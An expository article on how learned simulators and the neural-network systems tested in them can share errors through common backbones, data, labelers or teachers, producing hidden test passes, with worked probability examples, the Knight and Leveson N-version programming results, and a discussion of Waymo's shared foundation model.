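# Common-mode errors between learned simulators and the learned systems tested in them

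## What a learned simulator tests and what shared errors are

Engineers test drones, robots and driverless vehicles in simulation before live trials. In a learned simulator, neural networks trained on data replace hand-written code for drawing scenes, predicting the results of actions, or deciding whether a run succeeded. The system under test is usually a neural network too, and it may be built from the same earlier network as parts of the simulator. If so, the simulator and the system can err in the same conditions for the same reason. These are called common-mode errors, and they can let the system pass a test in conditions where it does not work.

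Military testers still have good reason to use simulation. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) quotes the Defense Science Board's view that conventional testing cannot cover every input an autonomous system may meet. Simulation can run thousands of cases, and live trials can then check a selection of them. The guidebook also warns that a simulation may lack features of the real environment that nobody thought to include, and that machine-learning systems are especially vulnerable to such omissions because they can depend on features a human would ignore.

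Suppose a drone has to find military vehicles. Its detector takes a camera image and returns a labeled box around each vehicle. The test team has few photographs of vehicles under camouflage netting, so it generates several hundred such scenes with a learned image generator. The detector and the generator both contain the same pretrained network, which represents netted vehicles poorly. When the team requests a tank under a net, the generator produces a more or less ordinary tank. The detector finds it, as it finds most ordinary tanks, and the test passes. In the field, a real net breaks up the tank's outline, and the detector misses the tank.

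The case is invented, but its parts are realistic. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and then tested it on real camouflaged ones. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how accurately it locates and classifies objects, was 86.6 on uncovered vehicles and 60.4 on vehicles under netting. These figures do not transfer directly to a drone's camera, because most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles were easy to see and the difficulty was telling one type from another.

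The other half of the case, a generator that cannot draw the camouflage, also occurs in the study, though with a different kind of camouflage. Two image-editing networks drew netting and foliage plausibly, but both failed on multi-spectral camouflage. The study attributes this failure to the probable scarcity of such camouflage in general image collections. The detector, however, lost least on multi-spectral camouflage (it scored 75.4, on four vehicle classes only). The editors and the detector therefore had different weaknesses, as one might expect of networks from different families. Three kinds of camouflage are too few to settle anything, and the study supports each half of the drone case without giving an example of both failures on the same camouflage.

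### The parts of the test

The system under test is the one whose real performance the trial is meant to establish. Here it is the detector, but in other trials it may be a control policy, a network that turns camera images into movements. Testers freeze the system's weights so that the same version runs in simulation and in the field.

A scene generator produces the images or other sensor data that the system receives. It may start from a text description or a coloured map that marks where the road, trees and vehicles should go.

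Single images are enough to test a detector. Once the drone acts on what it detects, for instance by descending for a closer look, the simulator must also predict the next view, and this is the work of a world model. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write it as a probability:

p(x_{t+1:t+H} | x_t, a_{t:t+H−1}, l)

Here x_t is the current state, a is the sequence of actions over the next H steps, l is an instruction such as "find the tank", and the x on the left is the states that follow. In most robotics work the state is what the camera records, so the world model is a video generator that takes actions as input. The policy chooses an action from a generated frame, the world model generates the next frame, and the cycle repeats. An error in one frame can change the next action and therefore everything later in the run.

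The simulator then needs a judge, the part that decides whether the run succeeded. For the drone's detector, the judge can be a simple rule that compares the boxes with the places where the tester asked for vehicles. When a policy runs inside a world model, the only record is a video. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, gave that video to a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, and used its verdict as the score. A judge can misread an accurate video or correctly read an inaccurate one, so *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) tests how well the judge reads the outcomes shown separately from how well the world model produces the right ones.

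Live data come from flights with real vehicles and real nets. Validation depends on matched trials, which run the same system under the same conditions once live and once in simulation. Live data usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. Much of the published work on world models uses no live data and instead compares the learned simulator with a conventional, hand-built one. Good agreement then shows that the learned simulator copies the conventional one, which may model netting incorrectly.

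### Backbones, fine-tuning and inductive bias

A pretrained backbone is a large network, trained on general data, that developers reuse inside other models. The detector that Stein and colleagues tested started from weights pretrained on four large image collections. Developers also build many robot policies this way. According to Hou and colleagues, they take a pretrained vision-language model, attach a part that outputs actions, and train the combined model on robot data. Other developers adapt large video generators into policies, and many world models also come from large video generators.

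Fine-tuning is further training of such a network on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. It can adjust every weight or very few. Low-rank adaptation, a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Stein and colleagues used it to adapt an image editor to netting with 24 pairs of pictures. Fine-tuning tends to preserve the effects of pretraining on anything the new examples don't involve, so a detector fine-tuned on uncovered vehicles keeps most of what the backbone learned, or failed to learn, about nets.

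A model's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some things easily and miss others because of its architecture and training method, regardless of the data. Two networks that share no weights or training images can still share a weakness, for example if the design of both favours surface texture over outline.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

These three words have official meanings, which the US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) lays down.

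Verification means checking that a simulation accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. The drone's generator might pass easily because its images have the right resolution and camera angle and its software runs as designed.

Validation determines how accurately the simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". The netting scenes should fail validation if someone compares them with photographs of real nets or runs the detector on both.

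Accreditation is the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. An accreditation authority bases that decision on evidence from verification and validation, which the defense manuals require to be documented.

The word "model" causes confusion because it means a representation of some real thing in modelling and simulation, but a network with trained parameters in machine learning. A learned scene generator is a model in both senses.

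### Two correlations

Developers presenting a learned simulator usually report how well simulated results agree with real ones. They run several policies in both settings and correlate the two sets of success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) ran six robot policies through the same 90 sessions each, once on real robots and once in a world model, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. The correlation was 0.983. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 for eight policies against a leaderboard of real-world results. Testers want this agreement between outcomes to be as high as possible.

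The drone case depends on a different relation, between the simulator's defects and the system's weaknesses. Every generator has defects, but some don't affect the test. For example, misshapen clouds make no difference to a detector that ignores clouds. A masking defect removes from the scene what would have triggered the system's weakness, as when the simulator leaves out the net on the netted tank. Random defects would sometimes mask a weakness by chance, but a shared backbone can make this happen much more often, which makes a false pass more likely.

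Good agreement between simulated and live results is not evidence against coincidence. Both are correlations involving a simulator and a system, but developers usually measure agreement across systems, averaging over conditions, whereas coincidence concerns which conditions go wrong for one system. Suppose five detectors find 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of vehicles in ordinary scenes, but each finds only 10 per cent under netting, which appears in one scene in twenty. The simulator reproduces ordinary scenes perfectly but draws netted vehicles as ordinary ones. The best detector then scores 90 per cent in simulation and 86 per cent live, the worst scores 50 and 48, and the correlation between simulated and live scores across the five is exactly 1. On netted scenes alone, the best detector scores 90 per cent in simulation and 10 per cent live.

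*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce drops in a robot policy's success rate between nearby conditions, such as two positions of an object on a table. On the pairs of conditions from one set of tasks, 95.2 per cent of the models' responses understated the size of the change. All seven models, including the one that best tracked overall success rates, also did poorly at reproducing the stages of a task at which different policies fail. These results are measured against a conventional simulator. They also don't point to a shared origin for the errors, since a world model that barely responds to changes in the scene would give the same result with any policy.

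*DreamTrue* (2026) describes a plainer masking defect. When a robot arm failed to grasp an object, ordinary world models tended to generate a video in which it completed the task. The line fitted to their predictions was y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate and y the predicted one. On that line, a policy that succeeds one time in ten would score about 18 per cent, while a policy that nearly always succeeds would score close to its true rate. The models therefore overrate weak policies most, and those are the policies a test has to catch.

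### The four outcomes of a matched trial

A matched trial has two results, one live and one simulated, and each can be a pass or a fail.

| | Passes in simulation | Fails in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes live** | Confirmed pass | Spurious failure |
| **Fails live** | Hidden failure | Reproduced failure |

The netted tank is a hidden failure because the detector passes in simulation and fails in reality. If the generator instead drew a glare that no real camera produces, and the detector failed because of it, that would be a spurious failure.

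Spurious and hidden failures can both occur without a shared backbone. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) took test cases for a driverless car from a simulator to a track. Of 8 live runs of cases that had failed in simulation, 5 were unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. The other 3 count as spurious failures. Of the runs that simulation had rated safe or marginally safe, 93.3 per cent were safe on the track, and the small remainder were hidden failures. Pass/fail results can also hide large differences in distance. In one case that simulation had rated safe, the car came within 1.94 metres on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Because live runs vary, a single mismatch may be due to chance, so a condition counts as a hidden failure only when the mismatch recurs.

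A spurious failure takes up the team's time, but it gets more attention than a hidden one because it leaves a failed run that somebody will investigate. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running the failing case in other simulators and attributing the failure to the system if it occurs in all three. Because this method starts from a failed run, it cannot find a hidden failure. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) starts from simulated passes and proposes repeating on the real vehicle only those in which some warning measure, such as the system's uncertainty, was high. This reduces the number of live trials, but it would probably not catch the drone's failure, since a picture of an ordinary tank gives the detector's uncertainty no reason to rise.

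Common-mode error is one possible cause of hidden failure, but a generator can also leave out the net even if it shares nothing with the detector.

### Why a simulator can be valid for one system and not for another

The official definition ties validity to a specific use, and the system under test is part of that use. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) separates measures that ignore the system, such as the similarity of real and synthetic pixels, from measures that run the frozen system on matched images and compare what it does. Even identical outputs can mislead. In the paper's example, a car gives the same steering command for a real scene and its synthetic copy, but responds to a pedestrian in the real scene and a road sign in the copy. To catch this, the paper looks for the smallest change to each image that would alter the output, then compares maps of where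 the two changes fall.

A later experiment by the same group shows that how well a generator matches reality can depend heavily on the system being tested. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) trained ten image generators and compared the outputs of three driving networks on 96 matched pairs of real and generated street scenes. One generator gave the best agreement for the network that marks drivable road (0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.38 for the baseline generator) and for the network that marks lane lines, but the worst for the steering network (0.25, against 0.36). Its pictures were so poor that they class it as a failed generator, but a tester who looked only at drivable road would have picked it.

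A simulator's validity can vary with the skill of the systems tested in it, even when they do the same job. In a comparison in *PrimeSim* (2026), a publicly released video model fine-tuned as a world model tracked the success rates of eight robot policies with a correlation of 0.91, but underrated the three strongest by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator tuned on familiar policies may also misrank a new one that reaches states the old ones never visited.

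Suppose a second detector, with an unrelated backbone, copes well with real netting and passes the drone test both in simulation and live. Its matched trials show no problem with the generator, even though the nets are still missing from the pictures. The first detector produces a hidden failure on the same pictures. A team that validated the generator with only the second detector would have no warning of the first detector's failure.

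## How a shared error produces a false pass

The simulated test does not reveal that the detector misses netted tanks, because the generator leaves the nets out of the same scenes. Let W mean that the system is weak in a given condition (it would fail there in a live trial), and D that the simulator has a masking defect there. A hidden failure requires both W and D. With D alone the pass is correct, as it is for the second detector in the same scenes.

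Suppose the team draws its test conditions at random from those the drone will meet. The share of conditions with a hidden failure is then

P(W and D) = P(W)P(D) + r·√(P(W)(1 − P(W))P(D)(1 − P(D)))

The first term is the overlap we would expect if the two events were independent. In the second term, r is the correlation between the events across conditions, and the square root is the product of their standard deviations. The formula holds for any two events, so it requires no assumptions about neural networks. A shared origin affects the overlap only through r.

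Suppose a system fails live in 5 per cent of conditions, and its simulator has a defect that masks failures in 10 per cent of conditions but never produces spurious ones. If the system's weakness and the simulator's defect are uncorrelated (r = 0), the simulator hides failures in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 per cent of conditions, and the simulated failure rate is 4.5 per cent. If r = 0.5, the correlation adds 0.5 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 3.3 percentage points. The simulator then hides failures in about 3.8 per cent of conditions, and the simulated failure rate drops to about 1.2 per cent, roughly a quarter of the live rate.

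| r | Hidden failures | Simulated failure rate | Chance of no failure in 100 simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 1.2% | 29% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% | 100% |

With these rates, r can range only from about −0.08, where no weaknesses are hidden, to about 0.69, where all of them are. A favourable correlation can therefore reduce hidden failures by at most half a percentage point, but an unfavourable one can increase them by much more.

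In every row of the table, a team that inspected a sample of generated scenes would find masking defects in about 10 per cent of them. The value of r changes where the defects fall. With r = 0 they cover 10 per cent of the conditions in which the system is weak, and with r = 0.5 they cover about 75 per cent. Even an accurate overall fidelity figure is therefore not enough to determine how many failures the team is missing.

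### More simulated trials

A run of 100 trials without a failure is good evidence only if a bad system would be unlikely to produce it. With r = 0, a system that fails live in 5 per cent of conditions gets through 100 simulated trials without a failure about once in a hundred attempts. With r = 0.5, the chance is about 29 per cent. After such a run, the team would in good faith report the usual bound, a failure rate below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

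Running more simulated trials narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the shared error. At r = 0.5 the simulated failure rate is 1.2 per cent, against a live rate of 5 per cent. A typical result from 100 trials is one failure, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent, wide enough to include the live rate. Twelve failures in 1,000 trials narrow the interval to about 0.6 to 2.1 per cent, and 123 in 10,000 narrow it to about 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. These intervals are sound estimates of the simulated rate, but after a few hundred trials they will usually exclude the live rate. Only evidence from outside the simulator, such as matched trials, can reveal the gap.

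### Redundant software

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s with programs meant to back each other up. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two fail on about three inputs in a million.

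Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

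Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 inputs would be expected to cause two or more failures. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

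Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but did at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot 180 degrees. One version with this fault failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of those same inputs and no others. All the common faults involved versions from both universities, so shared teaching is a poor explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested instead that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, though they also considered whether ordinary testing catches one-off faults more easily and so leaves the common ones behind.

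Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program, and they concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method doesn't work. Supporters of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what the experiment did.

### Shared difficulty and deliberate diversity

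Independent programmers can produce dependent failures without any contact, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

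P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The tosses are independent once the condition is fixed, so the dependence comes from not knowing which condition applies.

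The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. In one hypothetical but plausible case, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures and that a few inputs each cause up to a tenth of all programs to fail. The average program then fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Under independence, two programs would fail together on about 4 inputs in 100 million, but the variance term raises this to about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times the independent rate. To get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, an engineer who assumed independence would order five versions but need seventeen.

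The drone's generator and detector can share errors without sharing a backbone. Even if unrelated developers built them, both may do badly on netted vehicles because photographs of such vehicles are rare. Shared weights would add to this effect, so a team that finds r above zero can't identify the cause from that alone.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that different teams write by deliberately different methods, as Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, recount. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

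P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the coin example, suppose the second coin's probabilities are reversed, so that it has 0.6 where the first has 0.4 and 0.4 where the first has 0.6. Both coins then land tails with probability 0.24, less often than if they were independent. The model is the main theoretical argument for choosing a generator with a different lineage from the detector's. However, Popov and Littlewood thought a negative covariance unlikely in practice and were unsure whether anyone could estimate these terms for real programs.

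Their own contribution is that two programs that start out independent stop being so if developers debug both on the same test cases, because both keep the faults that those cases didn't trigger. The same might happen if a team tunes its generator and its detector on the same few pictures of netting. Both models would then improve only on the kinds of net in the pictures.

### Programs written by AI agents

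*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It kept the original specification, the 200-case screening test and the million cases that followed. Five agent systems, running 23 language models between them, wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening test, and 27 of those never failed on the million cases. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

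That is a smaller excess than the students produced, but the versions that failed often failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 121 of the 210 pairs that can be formed from the 21 versions that failed at least once, and 87 of those 121 pairs combined versions from different agent systems. The most common cause was a geometry error. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

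Redundancy still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, majority voting cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and the worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. But at the 95th percentile the number fell only from 429 to 419. Voting removed mistakes peculiar to one version but could do little about the shared one. The experiment used a single specification and one program from each configuration, so the exact numbers would probably change if it were repeated.

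A broader study with similar results, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. Both kinds of group worked on the same problems, so difficulty alone does not easily explain the difference, and using a single model seems to have reduced the gain further. Manual inspection showed that programs that failed on different inputs often contained the same underlying fault, so programs can share faults even when their failures rarely overlap.

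### Agreement as evidence

Working out the right answer for thousands of test cases is laborious, so engineers proposed back-to-back testing, in which they run two versions of a program on the same cases and investigate only those where the outputs differ. This method cannot detect a case in which both versions give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson mention two earlier experiments in which the researchers took agreement between two versions as proof that both were correct, so common errors could have passed unnoticed.

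Popov and Littlewood analyzed the worst case for back-to-back testing, in which two versions that fail on the same input always give the same wrong output. Testing then leads developers to fix only the faults that one version has and the other lacks. Running the two versions together would have protected against those faults anyway, so fixing them makes the pair no more reliable. The versions also become more alike, and with enough testing they would fail on exactly the same inputs.

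In a simulated test, the corresponding risk comes from the judge. Suppose the team replaces the drone's simple rule with a network that locates the vehicles in each picture and has the same backbone as the detector. Even if the generator now draws the net perfectly, both networks may miss the tank under it. Both would then report an empty scene, and the run would count as a success. The formula also covers this case if D includes conditions in which the judge misses the failure.

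### A shared backbone

The models so far take the difficulty of a condition as given. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, add the possibility that difficulty depends partly on the backbone. They study k models that do the same classification task, such as several banks' models assessing the same loan applicant, and ask how likely all k are to be wrong about the same person.

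Let q be the probability that a model fine-tuned from backbone B gets a particular input wrong, so that q varies with B. If every model has its own independently trained backbone, all k are wrong with probability (E_B[q])^k, where E_B is the average over backbones. If all of them share one backbone and only the fine-tuning is independent, the probability is E_B[q^k], and

E_B[q^k] ≥ (E_B[q])^k

Two or more models are more likely to all fail on an input if they share a backbone than if they don't, unless every backbone is equally good on that input. In that case, the two probabilities are equal.

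Suppose that one backbone in ten represents nets badly, and that a detector built on it misses a netted tank 90 per cent of the time, while detectors built on the others miss it 10 per cent of the time. The average miss rate is 18 per cent. Two detectors with separate backbones both miss the tank about 3 per cent of the time, and two with a shared backbone both miss it 9 per cent of the time. Five detectors all miss it about 0.02 per cent of the time with separate backbones and 6 per cent with a shared one. Extra detectors on the same backbone add little, because most of the risk comes from having picked the bad backbone. Cohen and colleagues conclude that rerunning the fine-tuning cannot in general repair a blind spot that comes from the backbone.

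### Where the analogy breaks

All these results except the judge's case concern several versions doing the same task. A learned simulator instead generates the test for another system, which weakens the argument in some places.

The first casualty is the guaranteed sign. When two programs do the same task, the extra term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula is a variance and cannot be negative. The generator and the detector do different tasks, so each needs its own function. Write w(x) for the probability that a system of this kind is weak in condition x, and d(x) for the probability that a simulator of this kind masks the weakness there. If the two are developed independently, then

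P(W and D) = E[w]E[d] + Cov(w, d)

This has the form of Littlewood and Miller's equation. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the equation to one model that writes software and another that checks it, which is closer to the simulator case than several versions of one program are. The covariance is positive or zero if both probabilities rise with a single underlying difficulty. Rarity in ordinary photographs might be such a difficulty for neural nets. Rarity did not behave that way for multi-spectral camouflage in the study by Stein and colleagues, where the image editors had far more trouble with the camouflage than the detector did.

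The backbone inequality loses its guarantee for the same reason. It compares the average of a power with the power of an average, which works because every model has the same q. A backbone that represents nets badly affects a generator and a detector differently. The generator might leave the net out, which hides the detector's weakness, or smear it across the whole vehicle, in which case the detector fails in simulation as well. Two programs fail together whenever both are wrong on the same input, but a generator's error hides a failure only if it makes the scene easier for the system. Counting the conditions in which both models do badly would therefore overstate the number of hidden failures.

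Eckhardt and Lee's result is also an average over many programs that might have been written. They note that two particular programs can fail on entirely different inputs even when this would not be expected from the population. A test team has one simulator and one system, and the r in the formula at the start is specific to that pair. The theory is a reason to suspect that r is above zero when the two share a lineage, but the team cannot calculate r from it.

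Ghanem proposes measuring the dependence as the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the worked example with r = 0.5, this ratio is about 7.5. He also claims that models with a common origin fail together when they build, defend and test software, but labels this an untested hypothesis. Existing measurements cover pairs of models doing the same or similar work, so they are only indirect evidence about the generator and the detector.

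Overestimating independence can do more harm with a simulator than with redundant programs. Ron and colleagues found that three program versions with partly shared faults were still better on average than one, so an engineer who overestimates their independence usually gets a smaller improvement than expected. A team that makes the same mistake about its simulator may cancel the live trials that would have revealed the error on the netted tank.

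## Listing what the simulator and the system have in common

The team cannot derive r for the drone test from theory, but it can find out what the generator, the judge and the detector have in common without live trials. It lists the weights, data, teacher models and design choices that went into each component, and looks for anything that appears in more than one list.

### Tracing each part back

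The first step is to identify the exact versions of the simulator and the system in the test. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the team should record a hash (a short code that changes if any weight changes) of each weight file.

Next, the team breaks each component into its parts. A detector is usually a backbone plus a smaller network that predicts the bounding boxes. An image generator may contain a text encoder that turns the request into numbers, a network that produces the picture, a tokenizer that compresses pictures into codes and restores them, and weights added in fine-tuning. These parts can come from different developers, and each has its own lineage.

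For every part of the simulator and the system, the team asks which weights it started from, which data trained it, and who or what labeled the data. The answers usually include older models, so the team asks the same questions about those. It stops at networks that began with random weights, or at a question nobody can answer. The team marks unanswered questions "unknown", because a reader would take a blank to mean that nothing is shared.

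### How a shared item carries an error into both

As with the netted tank, a shared backbone could hide a detector's failure to find a cold tank with a thermal camera, which records heat instead of light. A backbone pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned on thermal pictures of tanks during exercises may learn to represent a tank as a bright, hot shape. The detector then misses a tank that has stood idle overnight and is about as cold as the ground. A generator with the same backbone, asked for a cold tank, may draw a warm one, which the detector finds. The record should include the backbone's version because a new release may be either the previous network with extra training or an entirely new network.

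Two networks that share no weights can still have the same blind spot if they were trained on the same data. Suppose a navy trains a mine classifier and a generator of sonar images on one survey of a sandy bay. The classifier misses mines among rocks, where their echoes are hard to pick out. The generator has no examples of mines among rocks, so it places them on clear sand, and tests on its images would not reveal the misses. Comparing dataset names may not reveal shared training data, because datasets with different names can draw on the same sources.

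The simulator and the system can also share errors through their labels. Developers often run an existing model over unlabeled footage and train the new network on its output. If the labeling model misses trucks half hidden by trees, a detector trained on its labels will treat such trucks as background. A generator trained on images paired with the same labels will learn that a box marked "truck" always contains a fully visible truck. When a tester asks for a truck at the edge of a forest, the generator will put it in the open.

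A teacher model passes on errors through distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to copy the outputs of another. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, write the student's training loss as

(1 − λ) · (error against the true labels) + λ · (difference from the teacher's outputs)

The closer λ is to 1, the more the student learns the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. If a drone's vehicle classifier and the judge that checks it both learned from a teacher that confuses two types of armored carrier, the judge will mark the classifier's answers as correct when it confuses them too.

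An image encoder or tokenizer determines which details reach the rest of the network. For example, a tokenizer that replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one code from a fixed list can lose a power line one pixel wide. When that happens, a drone policy that reads its camera through this tokenizer cannot detect the line, and a world model that generates its frames with the same tokenizer does not draw it. In simulation, the drone flies through the place where the line should be, and the run counts as a success.

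Resolution and architecture can have a similar effect even when nobody reuses any weights. If both networks shrink every picture to 512 pixels across, a truck four kilometres away may take up two or three pixels of the detector's input. Distant trucks are just as small in the generator's training pictures, so when the tester asks for a truck at that range, the generator may draw one large enough to see.

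Finally, the list should include the team's written assumptions. Labeling instructions, test plans and requests to the generator often come from one document. If it states that hostile boats approach across open water, nobody photographs boats against a harbour wall to train the detector or asks the generator for such a scene. The condition is then missing from the test, so comparing live and simulated results on the tested conditions cannot reveal the problem. This is not strictly a masking defect, because the simulator distorts nothing.

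### The list for the netting case

The table below gives the list for the camouflage-netting test. The entries are invented, and the judge is the learned one that replaced the team's simple rule in the last section.

| Item | Scene generator | Judge | Detector | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone and version | Backbone A, version 2 | Backbone B | Backbone A, version 1 | Generator and detector: version 2 is version 1 with more training |
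| Pretraining data | Web photographs | Web photographs | Web photographs | All three: netted vehicles are rare |
| Fine-tuning data | 200 photographs from an army range, 20 with nets | None | 3,000 photographs from the same range, including the same 20 | Generator and detector: one kind of net |
| Automatic labels | Labeler L outlined the vehicles | None | Labeler L drew the boxes | Generator and detector |
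| Teacher model | Model T, teacher of backbone A | Model T, teacher of backbone B | Model T, teacher of backbone A | All three |
| Image encoder or tokenizer | Tokenizer K | Encoder of backbone B | Encoder of backbone A | None beyond the backbone |
| Resolution and architecture | 512 pixels, 16-pixel patches | 384 pixels, 16-pixel patches | 512 pixels, 16-pixel patches | All three: fine mesh may be lost |
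| Written assumptions | Nets are green and hang over parked vehicles | Same | Same | All three |

A team that filled in only the first row would conclude that the judge is independent. Backbones A and B have different names and may come from different companies, but both learned from model T. If T represents a tank under a net as a bush, the generator, the judge and the detector may all have inherited that error. Hidden training links like this may be common. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), most leading language models may already have been distilled from one another. This could affect judges built on vision-language models, since they contain a language model.

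The labeler, L, is just as easy to miss, because none of its weights are in the generator or the detector, and its name may appear only in the data preparer's notes. Suppose L overlooked most of the tanks under nets. The detector then learned to treat those tanks as background. The generator's pictures of them had no tank outline, so it learned to fill a tank outline with a bare tank. When the team asks for a netted tank, the generator draws a bare one, and the detector passes the test.

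The list shows where to expect common-mode errors, but counting the shared rows gives no estimate of r.

### One foundation model at Waymo

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, deliberately derives its driving system and the simulator that tests it from one network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Its December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes three components that come from this network: a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator in which the Driver trains and is tested, and a Critic that evaluates its driving.

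The foundation model has two encoders. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. It helps with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road. Both encoders feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and also generates the car's own path. Tsui's slides in *ML at Waymo* (2026) also list driving actions and predictions of other road users as outputs of one decoder. If the Simulator's traffic also comes from that decoder, other drivers in simulation may tend to behave as the Driver predicts.

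Waymo first adapts the foundation model to each of the three jobs, which gives three teacher models. These are too large to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo distills each one into a smaller student. The Driver on the road is one student, and the model that runs the mass simulations is another. Both descend from the foundation model, but through different teachers, so a list that traced each student back only one step would show no overlap.

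In February 2026 Waymo announced a new scene generator, the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a general model that generates interactive environments. Waymo did not specify in the announcement how this generator relates to the foundation model. If the new generator took over producing sensor data, the Driver and the Simulator may now have less in common than they did in December. A tester would also need to know whether Gemini and Genie 3 share training data.

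The World Model generates both camera and lidar data, and Waymo says further training transferred what Genie 3 had learned from video to the lidar output. On the road, one sensor may detect an object that the other misses. In a generated scene, one model produces both signals, so an object it leaves out could be missing from both.

Waymo justifies sharing by scale and joint development. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a Waymo post of August 2026, argues that the industry's earlier practice of building separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights becomes unmaintainable as a service grows. Waymo says that a few large models let the data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what matters, and that they keep improving with more data and computing power. In the December post, it adds that the Driver, Simulator and Critic feed improvements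 to one another. Waymo makes a similar argument for the World Model, based on breadth. It says most driving simulators learn only from their developer's own road data, while Genie 3's pretraining on a huge range of videos lets the World Model generate a tornado or an elephant on the road.

This argument is serious even for someone who cares only about false passes, because a better generator has fewer masking defects. In the last section's example, a simulator with masking defects in 10 per cent of conditions hid failures in 0.5 per cent at r = 0. Suppose a generator built from a shared foundation model has masking defects in 2 per cent of conditions for the same system. If r = 0.5, it hides failures in about 1.6 per cent of conditions, three times as many as the first simulator, despite having a fifth of the defects. It hides fewer failures than the first simulator only if r is below about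 0.13. Sharing can therefore be the right choice, but r has to be measured to justify it.

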